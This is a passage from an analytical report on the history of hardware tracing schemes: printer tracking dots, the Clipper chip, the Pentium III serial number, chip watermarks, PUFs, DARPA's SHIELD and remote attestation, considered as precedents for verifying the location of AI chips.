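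Outside researchers decoded the dots only after The Intercept put the pages online. The dots encoded the printer's serial number (29535218), its model number (54) and the time of printing, which was 6:20 a.m. on 9 May 2017 if the printer's clock was right. The date matches the one in the affidavit. Quartz concluded that analysing the dots was "probably not necessary" to find Winner and called reports to the contrary misleading.

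The dots probably played no part in identifying Winner, but this is not certain. The affidavit does not mention them, but an affidavit only has to justify an arrest and need not list every technique that investigators tried, so the omission does not prove that nobody at the NSA looked at the dots. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so no trial examined the question. The dots could have added little, because they identify a machine and a time, and the NSA's own records already named the people who had printed the report. Quartz suggests that the dots might have mattered if many more people had printed it, or if the leaker had used a printer outside the government.

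The case is therefore poor evidence that tracking dots catch leakers, though people often cite it for that. It does show how easily the marks survive. The newsroom had strong reason to protect its source, yet the dots were still legible in the published copy, 13 years after PC World had told its readers how to see them.

### The Dresden study and its software

A year after Winner's arrest, Timo Richter and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden published the broadest technical survey of the dots so far. They examined pages from 141 printers made by 18 manufacturers and found four coding schemes, including one that nobody had described before. They called tracking dots a feature of nearly all modern colour laser printers. Before the survey, EFF had decoded only one manufacturer's code, and not quite all of it. At about the same time as the survey, Peter Buck, a student in the Netherlands,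 finished a thesis that decoded a pattern used by HP, Kyocera, Lexmark and Ricoh. According to ScienceBlogs, Buck also found that one column of the Xerox pattern, which earlier researchers had taken for a separator, shows whether the machine printed the page or copied it.

The Dresden team also released free software that reads the codes and can anonymise printed pages. News coverage focused on the software, and Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* (2018) mentioned it in the headline. After the release, people who knew about the dots could generally avoid them without the expertise previously needed.

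The Dresden software has an unknown number of users, but it could fairly clearly help both criminals and whistleblowers who know about the dots and take care to remove them. Someone who forges a few notes on an office printer without much thought is as traceable as before, and so is someone who prints a political leaflet without having heard of the dots. Even careful users cannot be sure that a page is anonymous, because some printers may use marks that the software does not recognise, such as the second generation of tracking that EFF could not detect.

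Free software for evading the dots does little to hinder police pursuing casual counterfeiters, who would not think to look for it. It hinders police work more against organised groups, but many of those had not been using marked printers anyway.

### Printers traced and crimes prevented

The dots could succeed in several ways that are easy to confuse but need separate evidence. Police might trace a forged note to a printer, which might lead them to the person who used it and then to a conviction. The arrest might stop further forgeries, or the fear of arrest might persuade someone never to start.

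There is reasonable evidence that police traced printers. They sent requests to Europol for years, and Europol kept training officers to deal with them, which would be strange if the answers had been useless. There is much less public evidence of convictions. Officials and manufacturers said in the 1990s that the system had helped to solve crimes but named no cases. Europol's annual reports do describe successes against counterfeiters, including the four below, from its report on 2007 and its general report on 2009 (Europol, 2010).

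| Case | Result | What Europol says about the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia, June 2007 | 9 arrests; 57 printing plates, 15 machines and over 400 negatives seized | Eight months' work with Colombian, Spanish and US agencies |
| Poland, April 2009 | 65 arrests in all | Analysts picked out 25 key suspects from a million phone records |
| Bulgaria, June 2009 | Police broke up a group of 17 that had made fake notes with a face value of €16 million | Joint team of Spanish and Bulgarian investigators |
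| Spain, August 2009 | 16 arrests; materials for over €660 million in fake notes seized | Police were investigating a group that imported cocaine |

None of the accounts mentions tracking dots. In Colombia this is because notes made with printing plates do not carry them. The Spanish group had invested more than €400,000 in equipment and spent years preparing its print shop. Cronin had reported earlier that some networks hired professional printers. The dots could most easily catch casual counterfeiters, not people like these.

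This selection is biased against the dots, however, because an annual report describes the largest raids. It would omit a student who made a dozen fake notes on a colour copier, even if the dots had led police to the student. Europol also says its forensic support aims to determine the origin of the "materials and devices" behind counterfeits. That could include reading tracking dots, although the passage does not name BITMAP.

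Counts of forged notes are no clearer evidence of whether the dots reduced counterfeiting. The European Central Bank's *Biannual information on euro banknote counterfeiting* (2008) lists the number recovered in each half-year. The yearly totals were 594,000 in 2004, 579,000 in 2005, 565,000 in 2006 and 561,000 in 2007. This fall of less than 6 per cent came while Europol was centralising its tracing work, but it could have had many causes. The half-yearly counts also varied by up to 9 per cent around their average, so a reduction of a few per cent due to the dots would have been indistinguishable from ordinary variation. By 2009 the trend had reversed, and Europol reported that counterfeiters were producing a growing number of notes, though the total value of those detected fell that year because fewer were of high denominations.

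The same figures allow a rough test of whether the dots deterred counterfeiters. The dots became widely known between November 2004 and October 2005. If the news had frightened many counterfeiters, the number of forged notes should have dropped. The European Central Bank counted 287,000 forged notes in the second half of 2004 and 286,000 in the second half of 2005, so there is no visible sign of deterrence. These totals could hide an effect on amateurs, who may have made only a small share of the notes, though amateurs may not have read about the dots.

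Tracking dots probably helped police in some investigations and may have contributed to convictions that nobody has publicised. No public evidence supports the claim that they reduced counterfeiting. A better test would require figures that only the police and the manufacturers could supply, showing how many forged notes came from laser printers, how many of those the police traced, and what happened next.

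### The scheme in 2026

The scheme continued after it was exposed, and Lexmark reportedly joined the manufacturers' arrangement in 2008, three years after EFF's announcement. In 2017 EFF advised that it was "probably safest to assume" that all modern colour laser printers include some form of tracking. It also offered to publish any manufacturer's denial, an offer reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Printer steganography*. In 2018 ScienceBlogs observed that no manufacturer or state authority had published substantial information about the codes.

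Little appears to have changed by 2026. Hackaday (2024) wrote that readers' printers "probably" still add the dots, and outsiders can't be much more certain than that. The EU has since replaced the directive that Frattini cited with the General Data Protection Regulation, which doesn't mention printers either. Owners who want to know what a particular machine adds to its pages still have to examine the pages or hope the manufacturer will tell them.

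## The Clipper chip and the Pentium III serial number, 1993 to 2000

Tracking dots went almost unnoticed for about twenty years and stayed in use after they were exposed. Two American schemes of the 1990s were disclosed from the start and failed within a few years. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials with legal authority decrypt them. In early 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would contain a serial number that software could read. Few customers outside the US government bought Clipper, and Intel left the serial number out of its next generation of processors, launched in late 2000.

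### How Clipper gave access to calls

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls to anyone with the same device. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly planned a version whose calls police could decrypt, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government agreed to buy a significant quantity of the replacement, which cost more than $1,000.

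The replacement used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a cryptographic key and may release it only under agreed conditions. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the factory gave each chip a permanent secret number, the unit key, and split a copy into two parts, one for each of two escrow agents. Combining the parts produced the key, but either part alone revealed nothing about it.

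At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary session key to encrypt it. The chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained its serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key. Police who intercepted the call could decrypt the field with a "family key" common to all the chips. They then took the serial number and their court order to the escrow agents to get the two parts of the unit key, which they combined to recover the session key and decrypt the call. One phone's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation.

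Clipper was therefore a tracing scheme only in a limited sense. The serial number identified the chip that had made a call, but police needed it only to request the right key. Clipper gave them access to what people said but not to the phone's location, which the field did not record. Some documents call the unit key a "device key", but it was meant to unlock conversations, not to prove a chip's identity, and the escrow agents held copies.

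### The secret algorithm and the escrow agents

The NSA kept Clipper's encryption algorithm, Skipjack, secret. Skipjack used an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for the existing federal standard, so an eavesdropper would have had about 17 million times as many possible keys to try. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notice that made Clipper a federal standard, explains that the secrecy was meant to stop manufacturers from building phones that used Skipjack without the access feature. Everyone without access to the algorithm had to rely on a review by a few outside cryptographers with security clearances, who found no shortcut for breaking it but had limited time and resources.

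The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named NIST and a division of the Treasury as the escrow agents. Splitting the keys between them protected users if one agency was careless or corrupt. But both answered to the president, and the Treasury could also conduct wiretaps, which the National Research Council saw as a possible conflict of interest. NIST expected the escrow system to cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

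### Procurement, exports and the word "voluntary"

Clipper was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The administration hoped to spread it through government purchases and export rules. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said the Attorney General would soon buy several thousand devices. Once Clipper was a federal standard, agencies could also specify it in their contracts. The NSA later sought 750,000 computer security cards for the Defense Department, each containing Capstone, a related chip with the same escrow arrangement.

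Export rules gave manufacturers another reason to cooperate. The United States treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad and were unlikely to get one for a product the government couldn't break. In 1994 the administration said it would allow exports of Clipper products to most countries while continuing to restrict the most sophisticated encryption.

Critics doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. When the White House announced Clipper, it said that whether to restrict other encryption was a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. In February 1994 it said it had no intention of restricting encryption within the United States. But *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says FBI documents show that the bureau believed the government must make Clipper-type encryption mandatory. EPIC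 obtained the documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

The FBI had a practical reason to think so, since a criminal could avoid Clipper by buying a different phone. Officials replied that many criminals use whatever is at hand and forget that police may be listening. They were relying on carelessness, much as the central banks relied on casual counterfeiters not to know about tracking dots. But careless criminals would use Clipper only if most secure phones on sale already had it, which would happen only if the public wanted it.

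### The objections and Blaze's finding

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, 22 of them from government organisations. Nearly all the rest opposed the standard. The table lists some of the objections and how many industry organisations and individuals raised each one.

| Objection | Industry (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 19 | 213 |
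| The algorithm was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| US companies would become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The public needed guarantees against a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Other countries would not accept a secret algorithm | 2 | 7 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the 298 comments from industry and individuals, so these figures partly reflect its campaigning. Still, the opposition was broad. Discourse Magazine's *Sinking the Clipper Chip* (2025) reports that a petition by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility gathered more than 50,000 signatures, and that Apple, IBM and Microsoft also opposed the chip. The government approved the standard despite this opposition. Raymond Kammer, NIST's deputy director, conceded that the "vast majority" of comments were negative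 but said many reflected misunderstanding or scepticism about the promise that Clipper would be voluntary.

In 1994 Blaze found that users could defeat the access feature. The NSA had given him a related device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish his results. In June the New York Times reported the flaw on its front page.

NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the finding did not make anyone's calls easier to overhear, and added that people who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a phone without escrow. Government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a user willing to take enough trouble could nullify the feature. This was a reasonable engineering defence, because no design resists unlimited effort. But the statement also conceded the critics' point that criminals could easily avoid Clipper,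 and suggested that officials had known about a limitation without telling the public.

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, offering to work with industry on a different system that would not need a secret algorithm or special hardware and would let private companies hold the keys. Blaze's paper probably did not prompt these concessions, despite the timing. They addressed older complaints about secrecy, cost and trust, and the administration had already promised in February, before the paper, to work on software and other alternatives.

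By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its phone devices, including models without Clipper. The model that offered only Clipper went mainly to US government customers. AT&T did not hide the chip, but its product literature did not feature it, so customers had to know enough to ask about it, as Xerox's customers did with the dots. The effect of Blaze's finding on demand is unknown because there are no separate sales figures for the months before and after it.

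The government kept promoting key escrow in other forms. In 1995 it offered to relax export controls on software with stronger encryption if the keys were held in escrow, but industry again complained that officials had barely consulted it. By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules for mass-market products. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) says this appeared to satisfy industry but not privacy groups.

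### A serial number that software could read

The Pentium III's serial number was much simpler. Intel programmed a unique number into each processor at the factory. *Intel Pentium III* (Shimpi, 1999) quotes Intel's description of the number as an identifier for the processor "and, by association, its system". One instruction let software read the number, and another blocked access to it until the computer restarted.

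Intel said the number would make online commerce more secure. A bank, for instance, could accept a customer's instructions only from the customer's own computer. Companies could also use the number to keep track of their PCs. In *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for the British group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties, Gladman (1999) thought the number could help considerably in tracking stolen chips, but Intel did not appear to be pursuing this.

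The Pentium III serial number identified a machine, but the processor did not sign it with a secret key, so a website that received a number had to trust the software that reported it. Gladman doubted that the feature would add much security while the software on most PCs was insecure. The number also did not show where a computer was.

### The boycott and the off switch

In January 1999 the privacy groups EPIC, Junkbusters and Privacy International called for a boycott of Intel and turned its "Intel Inside" logo into "Big Brother Inside". In the ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*, Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the Pentium III's serial number to a Social Security number and said it would "follow you through cyberspace". The Newtown Bee reported that an Arizona legislator planned a bill to ban the chip from the state. The Dutch magazine Computable reported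 that the Center for Democracy and Technology was complaining to the US Federal Trade Commission. In November a European Parliament advisory panel asked members to consider legal measures to keep the chips out of Europeans' computers.

Some of the alarm rested on an exaggerated press account, repeated by the ACLU, in which a computer would send out its number automatically whenever it was online. ManualsLib's *Why would I want to turn off my processor serial number?*, a PC manual, said that websites could read the number only if the user let them download a program to do so, and that Intel did not collect numbers linked to users without their consent. But many people install programs without much thought, and the number could let companies connect a person's activities under different pseudonyms. Gladman worried about people who used pseudonyms to speak freely in repressive countries.

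Intel offered two ways to switch the serial number off: a small program that ran when Windows started, and a setting in the computer's built-in start-up software. The setting gave stronger protection, but PC makers did not have to include it and it was too technical for many owners. Intel recommended that the program block access by default but that the setting allow it. This left the number readable for a short time during start-up, and Gladman warned that an unscrupulous software company could use this to read it against the owner's wishes.

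Gladman complained that Intel had decided which risks its customers should accept without consulting them. He didn't object to the number in principle. Sun Microsystems already put serial numbers in its UltraSparc processors without comparable protest, which suggests that people objected more to numbering the chips in home computers than to numbering chips in general.

Intel left the serial number out of the Pentium 4 in 2000 and the last Pentium IIIs in 2001. The campaign against it is a likely reason, but Intel would also have lost little by dropping a feature of limited use to most owners. Intel later turned to identity schemes designed to protect privacy.

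### Why the schemes failed

Technical weakness was probably the least important cause of Clipper's failure. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end but that key escrow would have failed even with a sounder design. Even with a perfect access feature, a growing database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for thieves, and Clipper would still have required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost. The serial number's technical weakness was more basic. There was no way to prove that the number was genuine, so it could do little for the security of online shopping.

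Weak demand was the greater problem for both. Clipper largely benefited the police, while its drawbacks fell on buyers, who could choose a product without the access feature. Clipper is therefore a limited guide to AI chips, though Nvidia cited it in 2025 when arguing against mandatory controls. Software is easy to copy, but an advanced accelerator has few substitutes, so many buyers might accept a location check they disliked. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) similarly argues that physical assets are far easier to govern than nonphysical ones, and urges caution in using encryption policy as a model for AI.

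Foreign distrust of Clipper was predictable because US agencies would hold its keys. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy a product with an openly announced access feature, and called the lack of a coherent international approach a major failing. It didn't estimate the lost sales. Organised opposition made these problems harder to ignore, and it turned Intel's serial number from an obscure feature into a problem for the whole brand.

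### Would secrecy have helped?

Secrecy would have delayed the opposition. In a December 1992 memo quoted by Discourse Magazine, an FBI analyst feared that use of the "exploitable" chip would become public before officials could persuade the new administration to support it. But the secrecy also angered people. The National Research Council concluded that developing Clipper out of public view had tainted key escrow and made it difficult to discuss calmly.

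If Clipper's access feature had been secret, foreign customers might have bought the phone without knowing about it. Discovery would then have hurt AT&T more than disclosure did, because customers would have had reason to suspect its other products too. Discovery would also have been likely if police used the feature often. Under US wiretap law, officials normally notify people after a wiretap ends, and defendants learn in court about the evidence against them, so prosecutors would have risked exposing the feature by using evidence from it.

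Secrecy also would not have made the hardware cheaper or the access feature stronger. It might have kept Blaze from testing the chip, but the weakness would have remained, and others could have found it.

Intel could not have kept the Pentium III serial number secret and still used it for online shopping, because banks and software companies had to know it existed. But Intel could have launched it less conspicuously. In the 2010s, the company began adding a similar identifier, the Protected Processor Identification Number, with little public notice. This identifier helps engineers diagnose hardware faults, and no comparable boycott followed. The quiet introduction may have helped, but so may the fact that the identifier appeared mainly in servers, where few people are personally affected by a loss of anonymity.

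## Watermarks and fingerprints in circuits, 1998 to 2026

Websites could not verify the Pentium III's serial number, and the number did not identify who had designed the circuit. Since the late 1990s, researchers have worked on both problems. Physical unclonable functions identify individual chips from tiny manufacturing irregularities, and hardware watermarks help designers prove that someone has copied their work. Neither seems to have caused a public dispute like the one over Intel's number, probably because they trace parts and designs rather than people.

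### Theft, overproduction and recycled parts

Few companies design and make a whole chip themselves. Chip companies license blocks of circuitry from other firms, may hire a design house to turn the plans into a layout, and usually send the layout to another company's factory. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann et al., 2023) explains that this saves time and money but gives outsiders access to the design. An outsider could copy a block into its own product, and a factory could make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the extras.

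Other frauds involve finished parts. In some countries, people take apart circuit boards from discarded computers, relabel the chips and sell them as new, according to Scientific American. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018), a presentation for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, distinguishes counterfeits from clones. In its terms, a counterfeit came from the original manufacturer's production but is used, faulty or unauthorised, while a clone is another producer's imitation. Sellers have many opportunities to introduce either kind. For example, one component of the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, changes hands 15 times before installation.

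DARPA (2014) linked more than one million suspect parts to known supply chain compromises over two years. Some of those parts may have been genuine, and the count excludes any that nobody noticed. Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019) reported that nobody knew how many recycled or counterfeit parts the government was using.

### How a watermark works

Mapmakers sometimes add fictitious "trap streets" to catch people who copy their maps, an example used in the University of Florida's *Watermarking of HW IPs* (2021). Circuit designers have less freedom because the chip has to work, but they can usually arrange a circuit in a vast number of ways that work about equally well. A watermark limits the choice to arrangements that also fit the designer's signature.

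Researchers in California set out the principles of watermarking in a 1998 conference paper, *Watermarking Techniques for Intellectual Property Protection*, by Kahng, Lach and colleagues. A fuller version, *Constraint-Based Watermarking Techniques for Design IP Protection* (2001), illustrates them with a logic puzzle that has 556 solutions. The researchers converted a phrase naming their project, university and laboratory into 38 extra conditions, and only two of the solutions satisfied them all. A solution picked at random would have a 1 in 278 chance of doing so.

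On a real chip, the conditions can apply to the placement of standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of logic arranged in rows across the layout. The designer runs a text signature through a one-way cryptographic function, and the output determines which cells to mark and whether each goes in an odd or an even row. Anyone who has the signature can repeat the calculation and check those cells, which look like all the others to anyone without it.

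### The odds of a chance match

The standard measure of a watermark's strength is the coincidence probability. This is the chance that an unmarked design would satisfy at least as many of the conditions as the suspect design does. Suppose there are n independent conditions, an unmarked design has probability p of satisfying each one, and the suspect design fails x of them. The coincidence probability is then:

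P = Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to i = x

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conditions out of n. With 20 cells and an even chance for each, the probability of a perfect match is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. If two cells are in the wrong rows, 211 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns match at least as well, so the probability rises to about 1 in 5,000. With five wrong, it is 1 in 48, which is weak evidence of copying. The evidence strengthens quickly as marks are added. For example, a perfect match on 24 cells has a probability of about 1 in 17 million.

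These calculations assume that the conditions are independent. Kahng and colleagues concede that they often aren't, but consider the assumption a good approximation when there are few enough conditions. The designer must also have chosen the signature beforehand, since someone who chose one after seeing the layout might find a match by luck. Abdel-Hamid, Tahar and Aboulhamid therefore suggest in *A Survey on IP Watermarking Techniques* that a trusted body issue time-stamped signatures and keep a record of them.

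Even a very low probability of a coincidental match rules out only chance. The accused company may still have had a licence, or may have bought the block in good faith from whoever stole it.

### How well watermarks survive

The coincidence probability also does not measure how hard a watermark is to remove. In about 2004, Abdel-Hamid and colleagues examined a scheme that hides its mark in a circuit's control logic. For one small test circuit, the chance of a coincidental match was about 1 in 70 billion, but they estimated a 20 per cent chance that an attack would hide the mark without harming the circuit. The mark also added 143 per cent to the circuit's area. On a much larger circuit, the chance of hiding the mark fell to about 1 per cent and the extra area to 0.2 per cent, so the scheme suited big designs better.

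Researchers have studied how to remove and forge marks since the early days of the field. The survey reports that one team broke several watermarking schemes more easily than their inventors had expected. That team did not test marks in the placement of cells or the routing of wires, which the survey said would probably be much harder to delete. The survey also criticized the field for having no common benchmark like those for watermarks in photographs.

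Using a watermark as evidence can weaken it, because the designer has to reveal the signature and the marked positions to convince anyone else. According to the survey, explaining the method in a legal dispute could also expose other designs marked in the same way. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (Kahng and Liu, 2026) addresses this with PDMarks, a system in which everything except the owner's key can be public. The owner registers a time-stamped commitment to the key before releasing the design. Keeping only a key secret is better than relying on a secret layout, as Xerox's tracking dots did, because anyone who learned the layout could read the dots.

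Kahng and Liu tested PDMarks on eight layouts of publicly available designs. At least 96.9 per cent of the marks in cell placement survived to the final layout, and the combined probability of coincidence was below 10^−32 on every layout. They tried 5,000 wrong keys on each layout, and none passed. These are strong results, but the inventors ran the tests themselves and used design files. An owner who had only a rival's finished chip would first have to recover the layout from the silicon, which can introduce errors.

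Figures for watermark strength are hard to compare across papers. *ICMarks* (2024) reports a chance of about 1 in 10^113 that a 50-bit signature would match by coincidence. When Kahng and Liu applied the same method to their own test designs, the results ranged from about 1 in 130,000 to 1 in 10^26. The figure evidently depends heavily on the design and on how researchers calculate the chance of a match.

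There is little public evidence that watermarks have settled real disputes. Abdel-Hamid and colleagues describe proof in court as a goal but name no case in which a watermark provided it. Companies may have used watermarks in private settlements, which would leave no public record.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Every chip made from the same layout carries the same watermark, including any extras that a dishonest factory sells. A physical unclonable function (PUF) can tell those chips apart. It is a circuit that derives an identifier from small, unavoidable manufacturing variations, such as differences in transistor size. *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2018) dates the idea and the first silicon versions to 2001 and 2002.

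In one common type of physical unclonable function (PUF), two signals race along paths designed to be identical. Slight differences in the silicon determine which signal arrives first, and so whether the output is a 1 or a 0. Different inputs, known as challenges, send the signals along different routes. The manufacturer records a chip's responses to a set of challenges, and an examiner can later repeat some of the challenges and compare the responses. Heat and ageing can change a few bits, so the system has to tolerate or correct small errors. Engineers can also use a PUF to generate a device key for signing identity statements.

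Physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are meant to be impossible to clone, but this is not guaranteed. *Photonic Physical Unclonable Functions* (2020) cites several studies of how to imitate PUFs, one of which found that accurate modelling puts strict limits on their use. It also cites work on PUF-based radio tags to combat counterfeiting.

Random fingerprints can also be made without circuits. Route Fifty reported that DUST Identity, a company founded in 2018, applies microscopic diamond dust to parts and records the resulting pattern. This could help identify parts whose designers didn't include a PUF.

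### SHIELD, a tag smaller than a grain of sand

DARPA's largest public effort against counterfeit parts put the identifier in a separate chip. SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense), a four-year, $50 million programme announced in 2014, aimed to make counterfeiting too complex and slow to be profitable. Its contractor, SRI International, developed a "dielet", a chip 100 micrometres square and 30 micrometres thick that fits inside the package of an ordinary chip.

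To check a part, an inspector holds a radio reader close to it. The reader powers the dielet, which has no battery, and connects it to a server over the internet. The dielet uses a unique 256-bit secret key to answer a challenge, and the server checks the answer. Bernstein and colleagues say the whole exchange takes one to two seconds. The server needs a copy of every dielet's key, which creates the same risk of theft as Clipper's escrow database.

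The dielet was also meant to reveal tampering. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* describes unpowered sensors that register attempts to open the package or unsolder the chip. The dielet is designed to be too fragile to remove intact, which would make it much harder to transfer than the serial-number labels in the Super Micro case.

By July 2018 SRI had put a dielet in the package of a commercial chip and built the reader and server. In January 2019 DARPA was testing two prototypes and hoped to bring the price down to one cent each. The programme's final phase was supposed to demonstrate the system in an electronics supply chain. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, but on its page it reports no results from that phase and names no manufacturer or agency that adopted the tags. SHIELD therefore showed that engineers could build such a tag but did not show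 that it kept counterfeits out of military equipment. In 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote that there was still no formal process to ensure that hardware is trustworthy across the whole supply chain.

Even a reliable one-cent tag would have been difficult to adopt, because manufacturers would have had to install and register it and buyers would have needed readers. The tag also could not help with the many older parts already in circulation.

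### Origin, identity and location

The table shows which problems each kind of mark can help with.

| Problem | Hardware watermark | PUF or SHIELD tag |
|---|---|---|
| A rival copies a design | Can help prove copying | Little help |
| A factory makes extra chips | No help, because the extras carry the same mark | Can expose chips missing from the register |
| A dealer sells a used chip as new | No help | Can identify the chip, but records or sensors must show its history |
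| Another factory makes an imitation | Helps only if the factory copied the marked design | Can expose it |
| A smuggler diverts a genuine chip | No help | Can identify the chip if someone finds it |

The register of genuine chips matters as much as the mark, because if a dishonest factory can add extra chips to the register, they will pass as genuine.

None of these marks contains the chip's current location. A database can record where someone last scanned a part, and Bernstein and colleagues proposed logging each transfer in a shared ledger. But either record would be out of date as soon as the part moved, and nobody would know until the next scan.

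Someone also has to obtain the part, or at least communicate with it. Under the scheme in *ICMarks*, a company that suspects copying has to reverse-engineer the layout to find the position of every cell. *Verifying the Authorship of Embedded IP Cores* describes a less destructive method for reconfigurable chips, in which the designer buys the suspect product and looks for the mark in its configuration file or power consumption. A SHIELD reader has to be close to the dielet.

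This requirement is a much bigger obstacle to finding smuggled AI chips than to finding counterfeits. A defence contractor wants to know whether its parts are genuine, so it has good reason to scan them. The buyer of a smuggled accelerator also wants a genuine chip, but has no reason to let the US government examine it. Similarly, Scott Best of the chip company Rambus says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that companies have traditionally worried about authenticity in their supply chains, whereas diversion is a newer problem, and those who divert chips care little about traceability.

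Proving origin can also be cheaper than tracking location. In 2020 the chipmaker Infineon estimated that embedding location tracking in its products, using secure rooms at a subcontractor for final programming and testing, would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon chose instead to install a cryptographic key at the factory, which lets customers confirm that a chip is genuine. The extra $3 ruled out tracking for a cheap part, but a similar amount would hardly matter on a $50,000 accelerator.

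Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida described to Semiconductor Engineering another kind of watermark, in which neighbouring systems contact one another. If someone removes one machine, the others stop getting its replies. This can reveal a missing machine without an inspector's visit, but it shows only that the remaining machines are still together, not which country they are in.

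## Remote attestation: chips that prove their identity, 1999 to 2026

A website that received a Pentium III's serial number in 1999 could not check that it was genuine. That year, a group of computer companies formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to design a security chip for PCs. One of the chip's functions was remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement that someone elsewhere can verify. Nvidia has since built attestation into its data-centre GPUs. Proposals for locating AI chips by timing their replies also rely on attestation, including the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues.

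### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can check those signatures but cannot create them. The private key is the device key, while anyone may have the public key. A basic exchange has five steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a unique device key.
2. The maker signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
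3. Later, a verifier (whoever is checking the chip) sends it a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a message containing the challenge and any other information the verifier needs, such as a description of its software.
5. The verifier uses the maker's public key to check the certificate, and the public key in the certificate to check the signature. It also confirms that the message contains the right challenge.

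Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so without the certificate the verifier would learn only that some device had a key. The verifier also has to trust the maker not to certify anyone else's chips.

### Replayed replies and copied keys

Suppose chip A should be in a Malaysian data centre. On Monday a verifier sends it the number 4071, and someone records the signed reply. On Tuesday the verifier sends 9358. The table shows what happens to four possible replies.

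| Reply | Challenge sent | Number in reply | Key that signed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, from chip A | 4071 | 4071 | A's | Verifier accepts it, correctly |
| Tuesday, a recording of Monday's reply | 9358 | 4071 | A's | Verifier rejects the old number |
| Tuesday, from chip B | 9358 | 9358 | B's | Verifier rejects the wrong key |
| Tuesday, from another device with a copy of A's key | 9358 | 9358 | A's | Verifier accepts it, wrongly |

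The recording can't answer a new challenge, because changing the number in it from 4071 to 9358 would invalidate the signature, and only the device key can produce a new one. Real challenges are much longer than four digits, because someone who had recorded replies to 1,000 of the 10,000 four-digit numbers would have a one in ten chance of being able to answer the next challenge. A 128-bit challenge has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so even a billion recordings would almost certainly not include the right one.

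A fresh challenge does not protect against a copied key, because the signature shows only that the sender had the key. O'Gara and colleagues therefore conclude that location checks need keys that the chips' owners cannot read. Otherwise, an owner could move a chip and have another device answer for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue for this kind of location check. The maker can revoke a copied key's certificate, but only if it learns of the copy.

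### The Trusted Computing dispute

By 2003 the alliance had become the Trusted Computing Group, and computer makers were starting to install its security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Microsoft was planning software, first called Palladium, that would use similar hardware. EFF's Seth Schoen, who later helped decode Xerox's tracking dots, criticized these plans in *Trusted Computing* (2003). He accepted that the hardware could improve security and rejected some of the wilder claims about it, noting that the new PCs would still run existing programs and that the designs did not include a way to spy on users. His main objection was to attestation, because it could give other companies reliable evidence of what software people were running.

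At the time, some banks said their websites required Microsoft's browser, but people could set other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would have ended this, since the TPM would sign an accurate account of the computer's software. Samba, a free program whose developers had worked out Microsoft's protocol by studying it, let other computers act as Windows file servers. Schoen warned that Microsoft could also use attestation to shut Samba out permanently, although the company had not said it would.

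Owners could also lose control of their own files and programs. A publisher could stop people from moving a file to another computer, or force them to upgrade. Schoen cited an example from the security specialist Lucky Green, in which a program regularly downloads a list of banned documents and stops displaying them. Microsoft's design included none of these restrictions. Owners could usually get round such restrictions by altering the program, but attestation would let the publisher detect the alteration.

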